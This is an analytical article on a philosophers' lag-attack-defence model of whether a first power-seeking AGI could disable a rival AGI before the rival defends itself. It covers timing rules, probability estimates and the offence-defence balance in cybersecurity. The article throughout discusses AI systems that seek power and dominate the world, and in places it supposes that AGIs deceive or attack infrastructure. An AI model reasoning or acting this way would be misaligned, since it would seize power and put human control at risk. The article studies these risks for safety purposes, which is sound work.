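# Assumptions in models of whether a first AI to take off can attack before rivals defend

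## The question and the simplest model of it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Some researchers expect that developers will eventually build several AGIs, and that at least some will make their own plans and seek power to carry them out. These systems are unlikely to appear on the same day. The first would therefore have some time when no other AGI could oppose it, and it might use that time to disable later ones before they could protect themselves.

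Whether an attack by the first AGI would succeed depends on whether it can prepare the attack before the second AGI, which starts later, can prepare a defence. *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, contains perhaps the fullest abstract model of this race. The draft uses "AGI" only for artificial general intelligences that plan strategically and seek power, so its model covers only those.

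### Why a first AGI might attack

The reason to expect an attack at all comes from a more general argument, which writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer opponents, so a system that pursues such a goal has a reason to gather power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the resulting worry, which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, as one of two influential arguments that AI could bring catastrophe. They present it as a claim that holds under certain assumptions. *The Polarity Problem* does not defend the claim, since its definition of an AGI already includes seeking power.

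A second AGI is an obstacle to an AGI that seeks power. The second could compete for the same resources, block the first one's plans, or eventually overtake the first and attack it. The rival is easiest to remove before it has any defences.

The early atomic age is an imperfect parallel. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Readers argued over the case under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One commenter thought that an early attack on Soviet cities could have given the United States the whole world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a great deal of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A third argued that a state facing even odds of hegemony and ruin would probably hold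 back, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might think the gamble worthwhile if it cared about a very large future. It is therefore uncertain whether a leader would strike and whether the strike would work. The simplest model leaves out both doubts by assuming that the first AGI always attacks and that an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds.

### What counts as winning

Scholars of international relations call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one centre of power, two, or more than two. Some writers use "multipolar" more loosely for any system with more than one centre, according to the entry on polarity at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The looser sense is the relevant one for AGIs, so an outcome is unipolar if one AGI has disabled all its rivals and multipolar if at least two survive.

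Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a stronger notion, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Whether an agent has one depends on its situation. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. An agent that fully used such an advantage could set up what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

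In a unipolar outcome, one AGI has disabled its only rival, but it rules the world only if nobody else, including human governments, can resist it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come close to assuming that nobody could when they write that autonomous, power-seeking superintelligences would shape the future more or less exclusively. Readers who doubt that premise can still use the model to ask which AGIs survive the race, but not to conclude that a sole survivor would control everything.

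People who disagree about which outcome is more likely often disagree about how fast AI capabilities will grow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented under KatjaGrace's post that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a multipolar outcome is more probable, partly because competitors are close together and partly because hardware runs into physical limits. Both arguments compare how fast an AGI can gain power with how far behind the next one is.

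Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start from the same comparison. One would expect a unipolar outcome if the first AGI gains power quickly relative to the lag before the second. They find this too vague because it doesn't specify how many quantities matter or how they combine. They try to specify both in their lag-attack-defence (LAD) model.

### Where the model comes from

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini teaches philosophy at Rutgers University–Newark, and Simon Goldstein was at Australian Catholic University when they wrote the draft. Both were philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit. The draft appeared in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, an online series of work that the fellows posted to get feedback.

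*The Polarity Problem* seems to have no version later than the forum text, which is still labeled a draft. The Center for AI Safety's pages *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* and *Simon Goldstein* both list it without a journal, but list another paper by the pair as "published in AI & Society". It is best to treat the model as a proposal that its authors put out for comment.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wanted the model to help find measures that make a multipolar outcome more likely, because they tentatively judge such outcomes safer for humanity. If each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values, a single victor has only a ten per cent chance of being safe. In a large population, about a tenth of the AGIs would be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence as members of a coalition. This comparison assumes that each AGI's values are independent of the others'. If every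 developer relies on the same flawed method, having more AGIs doesn't make people safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also grant that persistent war among AGIs could make multipolar outcomes more dangerous than unipolar ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much less hopeful about a stable multipolar world because alignment is hard, but it recommends an international halt to dangerous AI development. Anyone who thinks unipolar outcomes are safer can use the same model and reverse the direction of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's recommendations.

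### Definitions and durations

Two conditions in the definition of an AGI come from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. The system must engage in agentic planning, which means that it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It must also have strategic awareness, which means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AGI can improve itself repeatedly and will do so if it is able. An AGI may therefore fight before it is superintelligent (far more capable than any human), but one that survives will probably eventually become superintelligent.

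An AGI is "released" once it autonomously pursues its goals. Its designers might release it on purpose or by accident, or it might release itself.

"Takeoff" begins when an AGI comes into existence and ends when it has been released and can plan and execute an attack or a defence. Bostrom instead uses the term for the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Under the first definition, an AGI might become superintelligent inside a laboratory before completing takeoff, or complete takeoff while still well short of superintelligence.

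An "attack" is any action by an AGI that permanently disempowers another actor if that actor has not mounted a defence. The definition doesn't specify the means, but it was written mostly with computer security in mind, where an attacker looks for a flaw in the other side's systems and a defender tries to find and repair it first.

Four durations then describe the whole race:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts.
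- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is the time an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and execute an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is the time an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and execute a defence.

Other factors, such as computing power, material resources or intelligence, matter only by changing these durations. Attacks and defences will both take longer if the first AGIs have no internet access when they complete takeoff, and both will be quicker if those AGIs are already very advanced at that point. An obstacle that specifically slows the front-runner shortens the lag.

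Economists and political scientists often model conflict with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources or capability into its probability of winning. One such function for a ground invasion takes the troop numbers on both sides and gives the number of attackers who get across the border. These models usually compare the two sides' strengths at a single moment. The LAD model is an unusual contest success function because its inputs are times and its output is always 1 (success) or 0 (failure).

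### The timing rule

The clock starts when the first AGI, the leader, begins its takeoff, which lasts for a time TT. The leader can start work on an attack only after takeoff ends. That work takes a further time AT, so the earliest possible attack comes at TT + AT.

The second AGI, the laggard, begins its takeoff at time LT. It also needs TT to complete takeoff and then DT to put up a defence, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT at the earliest.

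| Moment | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | 0 | LT |
| Takeoff ends | TT | LT + TT |
| Attack or defence is complete | TT + AT | LT + TT + DT |

The leader wins if its attack comes before the laggard's defence:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time stands on both sides. Subtracting it leaves the timing rule:

AT < LT + DT

The outcome is unipolar if AT is shorter than LT + DT. If AT is longer, the laggard can defend itself in time and the outcome is multipolar. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ignore exact ties because durations vary continuously, so the chance that two are equal is zero.

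For illustration, suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, the laggard starts 30 days after the leader, and after takeoff an attack takes 40 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. The leader can attack on day 140. The laggard completes its takeoff on day 130 and has its defence ready on day 150, ten days too late. If the lag is 15 days instead, the defence is ready on day 135, five days before the attack. If the lag is 30 days but takeoff lasts only 10, the leader can attack on day 50 and the defence is ready on day 60, so the leader still wins by ten days.

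That last change illustrates what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count as one of the main results of the simple model, that takeoff time has no causal effect on polarity. This is surprising, because much of the debate about AI risk concerns fast and slow takeoffs. Bostrom held that the shape of takeoff matters because a fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in capability. Takeoff time cancels out only if attack and defence times stay fixed, so what happens during takeoff can still decide the race by changing the other durations. Suppose the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 40 and a defence takes 20. The laggard survives, because its defence is ready on day 35, before the attack is complete. Now suppose a longer takeoff yields more capable AGIs that attack and defend ten times as fast. With the same lag, the leader wins easily, because its attack is complete on day 4 and the laggard's defence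 isn't ready until day 17.

If the lag is longer than TT + AT, the leader is ready to attack before the laggard's takeoff begins, which by definition means before the laggard exists. For example, with a takeoff of 10 days, an attack time of 40 and a lag of 60, the leader is ready on day 50 and its rival comes into existence on day 60. Until then, the leader's only target is a project that might produce a second AGI. The rule still gives a unipolar outcome, which is reasonable if the leader can stop the project. But stopping a human laboratory from finishing its work is a different task from breaking into a rival AGI's systems, and it may not take the same amount of time.

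### Why the rule favours the attacker

The lag always favours the leader. The condition for the laggard's survival can be rearranged as DT < AT − LT, so the laggard must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by more than the whole lag. In the example with a 40-day attack and a 30-day lag, the laggard needs a defence in under 10 days, a quarter of the time the leader has for its attack. If the lag is 40 days or more, no defence is fast enough, because the attack arrives by the time the laggard completes its takeoff.

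The same condition can be stated using the offence margin, DT minus AT, which is positive when attacks can be prepared faster than defences. The leader wins whenever the lag plus the offence margin is greater than zero. It therefore wins even with no lag if the margin is positive, and a negative margin stops it from winning only if the margin is larger in size than the lag. In the first worked case, the margin was −20 days and the lag was 30 days, so the leader had ten days to spare.

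The rule assumes a head start, but none of this shows that attacking is easier than defending. The rule is compatible with defences that take a tenth as long as attacks. How much the head start helps depends on durations that nobody has yet measured.

### What the model takes for granted

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions behind the simple model. In plain words they are these:

1. Fixed roles: the leader can attack or pursue its other goals, and the laggard can defend or pursue its other goals. The leader never defends and the laggard never attacks.
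2. Automatic behaviour: the leader attacks as soon as it can, and the laggard defends as soon as it can unless a successful attack has already stopped it.
3. Positional awareness: both AGIs know which of them began takeoff first.
4. Two agents: there is one leader and one laggard, and no third AGI.
5. Deterministic outcomes: an attack succeeds if, and only if, its target has not completed a defence.
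6. One round: the AGIs act once, and there is no second attempt.
7. Private deliberation: each AGI chooses what to do without information about what the other has chosen.
8. No bargaining: the AGIs cannot avoid conflict by striking a deal. The authors call this the rationality of conflict.

They relax the first four in the course of the draft and only sketch what might follow from dropping the rest.

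The eight assumptions differ greatly in how much they affect the model. Automatic behaviour is the strongest, since it leaves the AGIs nothing to decide. While it holds, whether an AGI can see its rival's choice makes no difference, and each AGI uses knowledge of who came first only to determine its role. Both assumptions matter more once the AGIs weigh their options.

The assumption that outcomes are deterministic, which is also part of the paper's definition of an attack, helps both sides. A nearly complete defence is worth nothing, which favours the leader. A complete defence never fails, and because there is only one round, the leader cannot try again with a better attack, which favours the laggard. The model also gives the leader no advantage for being more capable than its rival when it attacks, except to the extent that this makes the attack quicker to prepare. Some of the model's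 simplifications therefore protect the laggard, so it should not be read as the laggard's worst case.

The numbered list omits at least three assumptions. One is that people play no part in the race, although they might refuse to build such AGIs or find ways to detect and disable them. The authors set both possibilities aside. Goldstein has since written a paper about war between AI and humanity, which he introduced on LessWrong.

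The model also treats the lag as fixed. The leader cannot lengthen it by hindering the other project through means short of a full attack, and the laggard's developers cannot shorten it by copying the leader's methods or rushing out their own system once they learn they are behind. Real competitors seem likely to try both, and since the rule counts every day of lag in full on the leader's side, success at either could change the result.

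The remaining assumption is that every duration is the same for every AGI. The draft states this for takeoff time when defining it, but mentions attack and defence times only near the end. In the simple model, only the equal takeoff times matter. The leader never defends and the laggard never attacks, so AT is always the leader's attack time and DT is always the laggard's defence time, and how long either would need for the other task is irrelevant. But both AGIs go through takeoff, so if one does it faster, TT no longer cancels and the difference between their takeoff times has to be included in the rule.

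## What the timing rule implies when timings are uncertain or unequal

Because the lag, attack and defence times are uncertain, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to calculate the probability of a unipolar outcome from the timing rule. The first uses only the ranking of the three durations by length, and the second requires a probability distribution for each.

### Ranking the three durations

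The leader is sure to win if defence takes longer than attack (DT > AT) or if the lag is longer than the attack time (LT > AT). At least one of these conditions holds in four of the six possible orders of the three durations. In the other two, attack time is the longest and the order doesn't determine the outcome. For example, a 40-day attack succeeds if the lag is 30 days and defence takes 20, because 40 is less than their total of 50. It fails if the lag is 25 days and defence takes 10, a total of 35, although the order is the same.

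Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who is confident that the lag will last months and that attack and defence will take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. They suggest these probabilities:

| Order, longest first | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | Leader wins | 0.70 |
| LT, DT, AT | Leader wins | 0.20 |
| DT, AT, LT | Leader wins | 0.01 |
| DT, LT, AT | Leader wins | 0.01 |
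| AT, LT, DT | Depends on the exact durations | 0.04 |
| AT, DT, LT | Depends on the exact durations | 0.04 |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound because the leader may also win in some of the remaining cases. The three orders in which LT exceeds AT add up to 0.91 on their own, so someone who accepts such a long lag hardly needs a view on whether attack or defence is quicker.

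A low bound is much less informative than a high one, because the leader could still be the likely winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the bound would be far smaller for someone who expects slow attacks, quick defences and a modest lag. Suppose one is almost sure that an attack takes about 30 days, the lag is about 20 and a defence takes about 15. Attack time is then almost certainly the longest of the three, so the bound is close to zero. But the lag and defence add up to about 35 days, so the leader wins by about five days.

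Someone with no idea about the durations might give each of their six possible orders a probability of one sixth, which makes the bound two thirds. That number comes from the form of the rule, which puts two durations on the leader's side and one on the laggard's, and isn't evidence about AGIs. Not knowing the durations is also a poor reason to think that all six orders are equally likely.

### Putting a distribution on each duration

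The second method uses the leader's margin, LT + DT − AT, which is the time by which the attack beats the defence. The leader wins if the margin is above zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume for illustration that each duration follows a normal distribution, a bell curve whose mean sets its centre and whose standard deviation (SD) sets its spread. About 95 per cent of the probability lies within two SDs of the mean.

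If the durations are also independent, the margin is normal too. Its mean is the mean lag plus the mean defence time minus the mean attack time. Its SD is the square root of the sum of the three squared SDs. The draft doesn't mention independence, but this formula reproduces both of its results.

The draft's first example uses a lag with a mean of 60 and an SD of 3, an attack time with a mean of 6 and an SD of 1, and a defence time with a mean of 3 and an SD of 1. The draft gives no units, so this section assumes days. The mean margin is then 57 days with an SD of about 3.3, and the leader is practically certain to win.

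The second example has a lag of 15 days (SD 3), an attack time of 30 (SD 3) and a defence time of 3 (SD 1). By hand:

Mean margin = 15 + 3 − 30 = −12

SD of the margin = √(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19 ≈ 4.4

The leader wins only if the margin comes out at least 2.75 SDs above its mean, which has a probability of about 0.003.

This looks decisive only because the SDs are so small. An SD of 3 on a 15-day lag means being 95 per cent sure the lag will be between about 9 and 21 days. That much confidence seems hard to justify for systems that don't exist yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises Bostrom's categories for the transition to superintelligence, which range from minutes to centuries.

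Suppose the means stay the same but the SDs of the lag and the attack time rise from 3 to 15. The SD of the margin becomes √(15² + 15² + 1²), or about 21.2. Zero is then 0.57 SDs above the mean margin, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.003 to about 0.29. If the leader were instead ahead on average, with a mean margin of +12 days, the larger SDs would lower its chance from 0.997 to 0.71.

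A normal distribution also gives some probability to negative durations, which are impossible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is safe to ignore unless extremely precise predictions are needed. That is reasonable for their examples, but a lag with a mean of 15 and an SD of 15 comes out negative about 16 per cent of the time. Gamma distributions, which never go below zero, give the leader a chance of about 0.24 with the same means and SDs. The large increase therefore remains when negative durations are ruled out, although the exact figure depends on the shape of the distributions.

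### When the durations are correlated

The independence of attack and defence times is doubtful, because some causes, such as a lack of internet access, affect both. The margin includes the difference DT − AT, so these shared effects tend to cancel.

If the attack takes an average of 40 days (SD 12), defence takes 20 (SD 6) and the lag is 15 (SD 3), the leader is 5 days behind on average. If the durations are independent, the margin has an SD of about 13.7 days and the leader wins with a probability of 0.36. If attack and defence times are instead perfectly correlated, they jointly contribute only 12 − 6 = 6 days to the SD. The SD of the margin then falls to about 6.7 days, and the leader's probability of winning falls to 0.23.

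The lag and the attack time could be correlated in either direction. Faster AI progress might shorten both, but a sudden jump in capability might lengthen the lag and shorten the attack time. In the example with the wider SDs, where the leader's chance was 0.29, a correlation of 0.8 lowers that chance to about 0.10, and a correlation of −0.8 raises it to about 0.34. The correlation doesn't change the mean margin of −12 days, so if the margin is normally distributed, the leader's chance stays below 0.5 whatever the correlation.

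The method of six orders avoids this problem. Someone who puts a probability on "the lag is longest and defence is shortest" judges the three durations together, so any correlation is already part of the judgement.

### Making both sides faster or slower

The rule also shows what happens if something changes attack and defence times in the same proportion. Multiply both by a factor k, where a k below 1 means faster action and a k above 1 means slower action. The leader wins if

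k × AT < LT + k × DT

which rearranges to

k × (AT − DT) < LT

If attacks are quicker than defences, the left side is negative and the leader wins for every k. If attacks are slower, the leader wins only when k is less than LT ÷ (AT − DT), which is always true for a small enough k. Faster action reduces the laggard's advantage in preparation time, so it favours the leader unless the lag shrinks in proportion.

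Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on the reverse effect when they propose limiting AGIs' access to resources. They expect scarcer resources to lengthen attack times, and perhaps defence times, without changing the lag. In their example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins because its attack finishes at 100, just before the laggard's defence is ready at 101. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50 per cent longer, the attack finishes at 150 but the defence is ready at 126 (75 + 51), so the laggard survives.

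The example uses a slowdown of 50 per cent, but anything over 2 per cent would reverse the result, because the threshold for k is 51 ÷ 50 = 1.02. The example shows the direction of the effect, but because it starts so close to a tie, it gives little indication of how large a slowdown other cases would need. With the mean durations from their first normal example (a lag of 60, an attack of 6 and a defence of 3), the threshold is 20, so attack and defence would have to take more than twenty times as long. If attacks are quicker than defences, slowing both equally never saves the laggard. Only a measure that slowed attacks more than defences could save it.

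The proposal also depends on the lag staying at 51. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say elsewhere in the draft that limiting resources would slow AGI research generally, which they count as a benefit because it gives people more time to respond. Slower research could easily delay the second AGI more than the first, since the second project has more work left to do. If the lag also grows by 50 per cent, to 76.5, the leader wins again. The table shows the results of several such changes under the timing rule.

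| Change to the example | AT | DT | LT | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Attack and defence 50 per cent slower | 150 | 75 | 51 | −24 |
| All three 50 per cent longer | 150 | 75 | 76.5 | +1.5 |
| Attack and defence twice as fast | 50 | 25 | 51 | +26 |
| All three halved | 50 | 25 | 25.5 | +0.5 |
| Lag alone halved | 100 | 50 | 25.5 | −24.5 |

It therefore matters whether the lag would shrink as everything else got faster, and the speed-up could be large. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

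Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could benefit from this kind of acceleration. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years might be worth as much as that 30-year lead. He thought a project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

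Kokotajlo later corrected this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. Two projects that follow the same path and share nothing will stay the same amount of time apart. But if most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, its rivals speed up too and its lead in time shrinks.

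Under the timing rule, who benefits from a speed-up therefore depends on what gets faster. Faster research before the second AGI exists would probably shorten the lag, which helps the laggard. If instead the AGIs are more capable after takeoff, attack and defence times shrink but the lag doesn't, which helps the leader.

A common factor k may also be too simple, because intelligence doesn't speed up every task equally. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that testing a hypothesis in the physical world takes a minimum amount of time no matter how intelligent the tester is. In its model, making a task harder increased a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one to 7.5 times, mainly because the ordinary agent wasted more time. The superintelligent agent went from 12 steps to 13.

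Such a minimum can reverse the scaling result. Suppose that an attack takes 40 days, including 30 days of physical tests that cannot be sped up, while a defence takes 20 days of software work. With a lag of 15 days, the laggard finishes its defence 5 days before the attack is ready. If the AGIs think ten times as fast and the lag stays the same, the attack takes 31 days, the defence takes 2, and the laggard's margin grows to 14 days. If the whole 40-day attack could be sped up tenfold, the leader would win. A defence that required new hardware would instead protect the leader's advantage.

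### When the AGIs differ

To allow for AGIs that work at different speeds, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving each one its own takeoff, attack and defence times. With 1 for the leader and 2 for the laggard, the rule becomes

TT1 + AT1 < LT + TT2 + DT2

What counts now is the gap between the moments when the two AGIs complete takeoff, which is LT + TT2 − TT1.

Suppose the laggard starts 60 days after the leader, an attack takes 40 days and a defence takes 20. If both takeoffs last 100 days, the leader completes its attack on day 140 and wins, because the laggard's defence would not be ready until day 180. If the laggard's takeoff instead lasts only 50 days, perhaps because its developers have better hardware or have learned from the first project, it completes takeoff on day 110, only 10 days after the leader. The laggard then survives, because its defence is ready on day 130, 10 days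 before the leader can complete its attack.

If the laggard's takeoff lasted 30 days, the laggard would complete takeoff on day 90, before the leader. The simple model doesn't clearly cover this case, because it measures the lag from the start of takeoff but treats the first AGI to complete takeoff as the attacker. When takeoff times are equal, the first AGI to start takeoff is always the first to complete it.

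Takeoff times matter even if both AGIs take off equally fast on average. If each takeoff time in the second normal example varies independently with an SD of 10 days around the same mean, the SD of the margin rises from 4.4 to about 14.8 days, and the leader's chance rises from 0.003 to about 0.21. The claim that takeoff time is irrelevant to polarity therefore requires the two takeoffs to be equally long in each case, not just on average.

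Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein keep the durations equal because the more detailed rule would require probability distributions for more quantities. They think the simpler versions strike the right balance between detail and ease of use. But they say someone might want the extra detail because AGIs with human values may be slower than others. Alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match human values, puts additional constraints on a system, which could impose an "alignment tax" that makes aligned systems slightly less capable.

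The effect of such a tax depends on which AI it slows. Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, the lag is 30, an attack takes 40 and a defence takes 20. The leader's attack then comes on day 140, 10 days before the laggard's defence is ready. If only the leader is aligned and each of its stages takes 10 per cent longer, its attack comes on day 154, and the unaligned laggard survives. If only the laggard is aligned and is slowed by the same percentage, its defence is ready on day 162, and the unaligned leader wins by 22 days. Most of the delay comes from takeoff, the longest stage. If a cautious developer also spends an extra month on tests before release, takeoff lengthens by that month, and its AGI's attack or defence comes a full month later.

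Evidence about the tax comes from current language models. The idea goes back to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *Safety Tax* (2025) first trained models to reason at length and then trained them to be safe. The safety training restored safety that the reasoning training had eroded, but it lowered reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on examples with safety reasoning, but it also reduced accuracy more. The paper concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when models are trained in this order.

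Later work suggests that conclusion is too strong. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the trade-off depends on how developers train and test their models, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the tax as any drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks after safety training. Their method checks whether each safety update would make reasoning worse and removes the part that would. They report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Their mathematical guarantee is only a first-order approximation, so it is most reliable when each update is small.

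These experiments measure accuracy on tests, but applying the timing rule requires an estimate of delay in days. A model might lose a few points on a mathematics benchmark and take no longer to plan a defence, or lose none and still spend months in safety testing. The size of any alignment tax on the race is therefore unknown, as is the lead an aligned AGI would need to make up for it.

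## How long lag, attack and defence might take

The examples so far have used invented durations. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't estimate the lag, attack time or defence time in days, but they argue provisionally that defence probably takes longer than attack (DT > AT) and that the lag is probably longer than the attack time (LT > AT). The leader wins if either claim is true.

Their argument about defence draws on research into the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Based on studies of computer security, they say the balance favours offence when both sides invest little and may shift towards defence when both invest a lot.

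Their argument about the lag is much less developed. They say that more AGI projects would shorten it by filling the gaps between levels of capability, and that unpredictable jumps in capability could lengthen it by putting one project far ahead. They don't estimate either effect or compare the lag with how long an attack would take.

### Two sides looking for the same flaws

The claim about investment comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They model an attacker who searches a defender's software for zero days, which are flaws that its developers and users don't know about. The attacker gains a zero day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose the software has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

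min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that effort finds flaws at a constant rate until none are left. With ten flaws and equal effort, it gives the middle column below.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one zero day |
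|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls to zero. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker usually has one that the defender missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Germany exploited the gap in France's border fortifications in 1940, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have helped the defence.

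The last column, which is not in their paper, follows from the same set-up if each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws at random. It matters more for the LAD model if one zero day is enough to disable the laggard. In that case, high investment protects the laggard only if it finds almost every flaw.

Neither column gives a duration, because the model lets both sides search for a fixed period and then counts the results. In the LAD model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. Suppose each side finds one flaw a day and one zero day is enough for an attack. An attack then takes about a day, and a complete defence takes ten days. If both sides search twice as fast, the attack takes half a day and the defence five days. Defence still takes ten times as long, so extra investment on both sides never changes which finishes first.

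The result changes if an attack needs many zero days at once, perhaps because the laggard runs on several different systems. Suppose it needs six of the ten. An attacker that starts searching at the same time as the defender never has six usable flaws at once, because after five days it has found at most five, and from then on at most five remain unrepaired. But if the attacker can search the laggard's systems for six days before the laggard starts, it finds the six it needs. The search model therefore supports DT > AT if a few flaws are enough, but otherwise the outcome may depend on the lag.

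An advantage for offence does not by itself show that defence takes longer than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reason that if offence is favoured, investment affects attack time more than defence time, and so DT > AT. But if investment cuts attack time from 100 days to 60 and defence time from 30 to 20, attack time has fallen more and is still three times as long as defence time.

Assuming that the two sides discover flaws independently also favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they think automated tools might make this more likely. Two AGIs built in similar ways might also search in similar ways. That would help a laggard that starts at about the same time, but a leader with a long head start would still find each flaw first.

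### Doubts about a general advantage

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that one can assess the balance between offence and defence in computer conflict only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. She accepts that attackers have an advantage when both sides hunt for randomly distributed flaws in a complex system. But a defender has full access to its own system while an attacker has only limited ways in, and a well-run organisation can check software before using it. She attributes most of the apparent advantage of offence to attackers' relatively simple goals and defenders' poor management.

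Both explanations may fit AGIs badly. An AGI that constantly checks its own systems might avoid the management failures that help ordinary hackers. Permanently disabling a rival is also much harder than stealing some files.

Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities that she attributes to the United States and Israel. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The greatest expense was intelligence, because the attackers needed to know how the machinery worked in practice, and much of that knowledge was not on any computer. An AGI could supply skilled labour cheaply, but it might still have to wait for this kind of information. But high costs don't rule out an attack, since the perceived benefits of Stuxnet far exceeded its costs.

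Cost is only one of several things people mean by the offence-defence balance. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the term can also refer to the extent of damage, vulnerability or difficulty, and asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful. The timing rule needs only durations, and an attack's cost does not determine how long it takes, so studies of the balance by cost are indirect evidence at best.

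There is also disagreement about how AI affects the balance between attack and defence. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that automation helps defence more because attack requires creative deception. That reason seems weaker for AGIs, which can plan strategically by the model's definition and might be good at deceiving.

### Finding flaws is faster than repairing them

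AI systems already search for software flaws at a large scale. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, spent two weeks searching the browser for flaws with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Intel 471 reports that they identified 112 issues, 22 of which received entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

In April, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave selected companies early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder reported, from the company's account, that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. In public records, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement. The timing suggests AI caused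 much of the increase, but more people may also have been looking for flaws.

Anthropic said that people could not verify and fix the flaws as fast as the model found them. At the time of the April announcement, 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found still needed attention, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. That figure partly reflects how recent the discoveries were, so it doesn't measure how long repairs usually take.

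Users then have to install each repair, which can take much longer than writing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes infrastructure software that stays unrepaired for years or even decades. Some systems cannot stop running for an update, some need old software to stay compatible with other equipment, and some run software from companies that no longer exist. This "patch lag" is much shorter for browsers such as Chrome, which receive frequent updates.

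It is unclear which of these cases an AGI would resemble. Its developer could update its own code quickly, and the AGI might do so without waiting for human approval. But the AGI would depend on electricity, cooling and networks that other organisations run. A leader that could not break into its rival's software might attack those systems instead.

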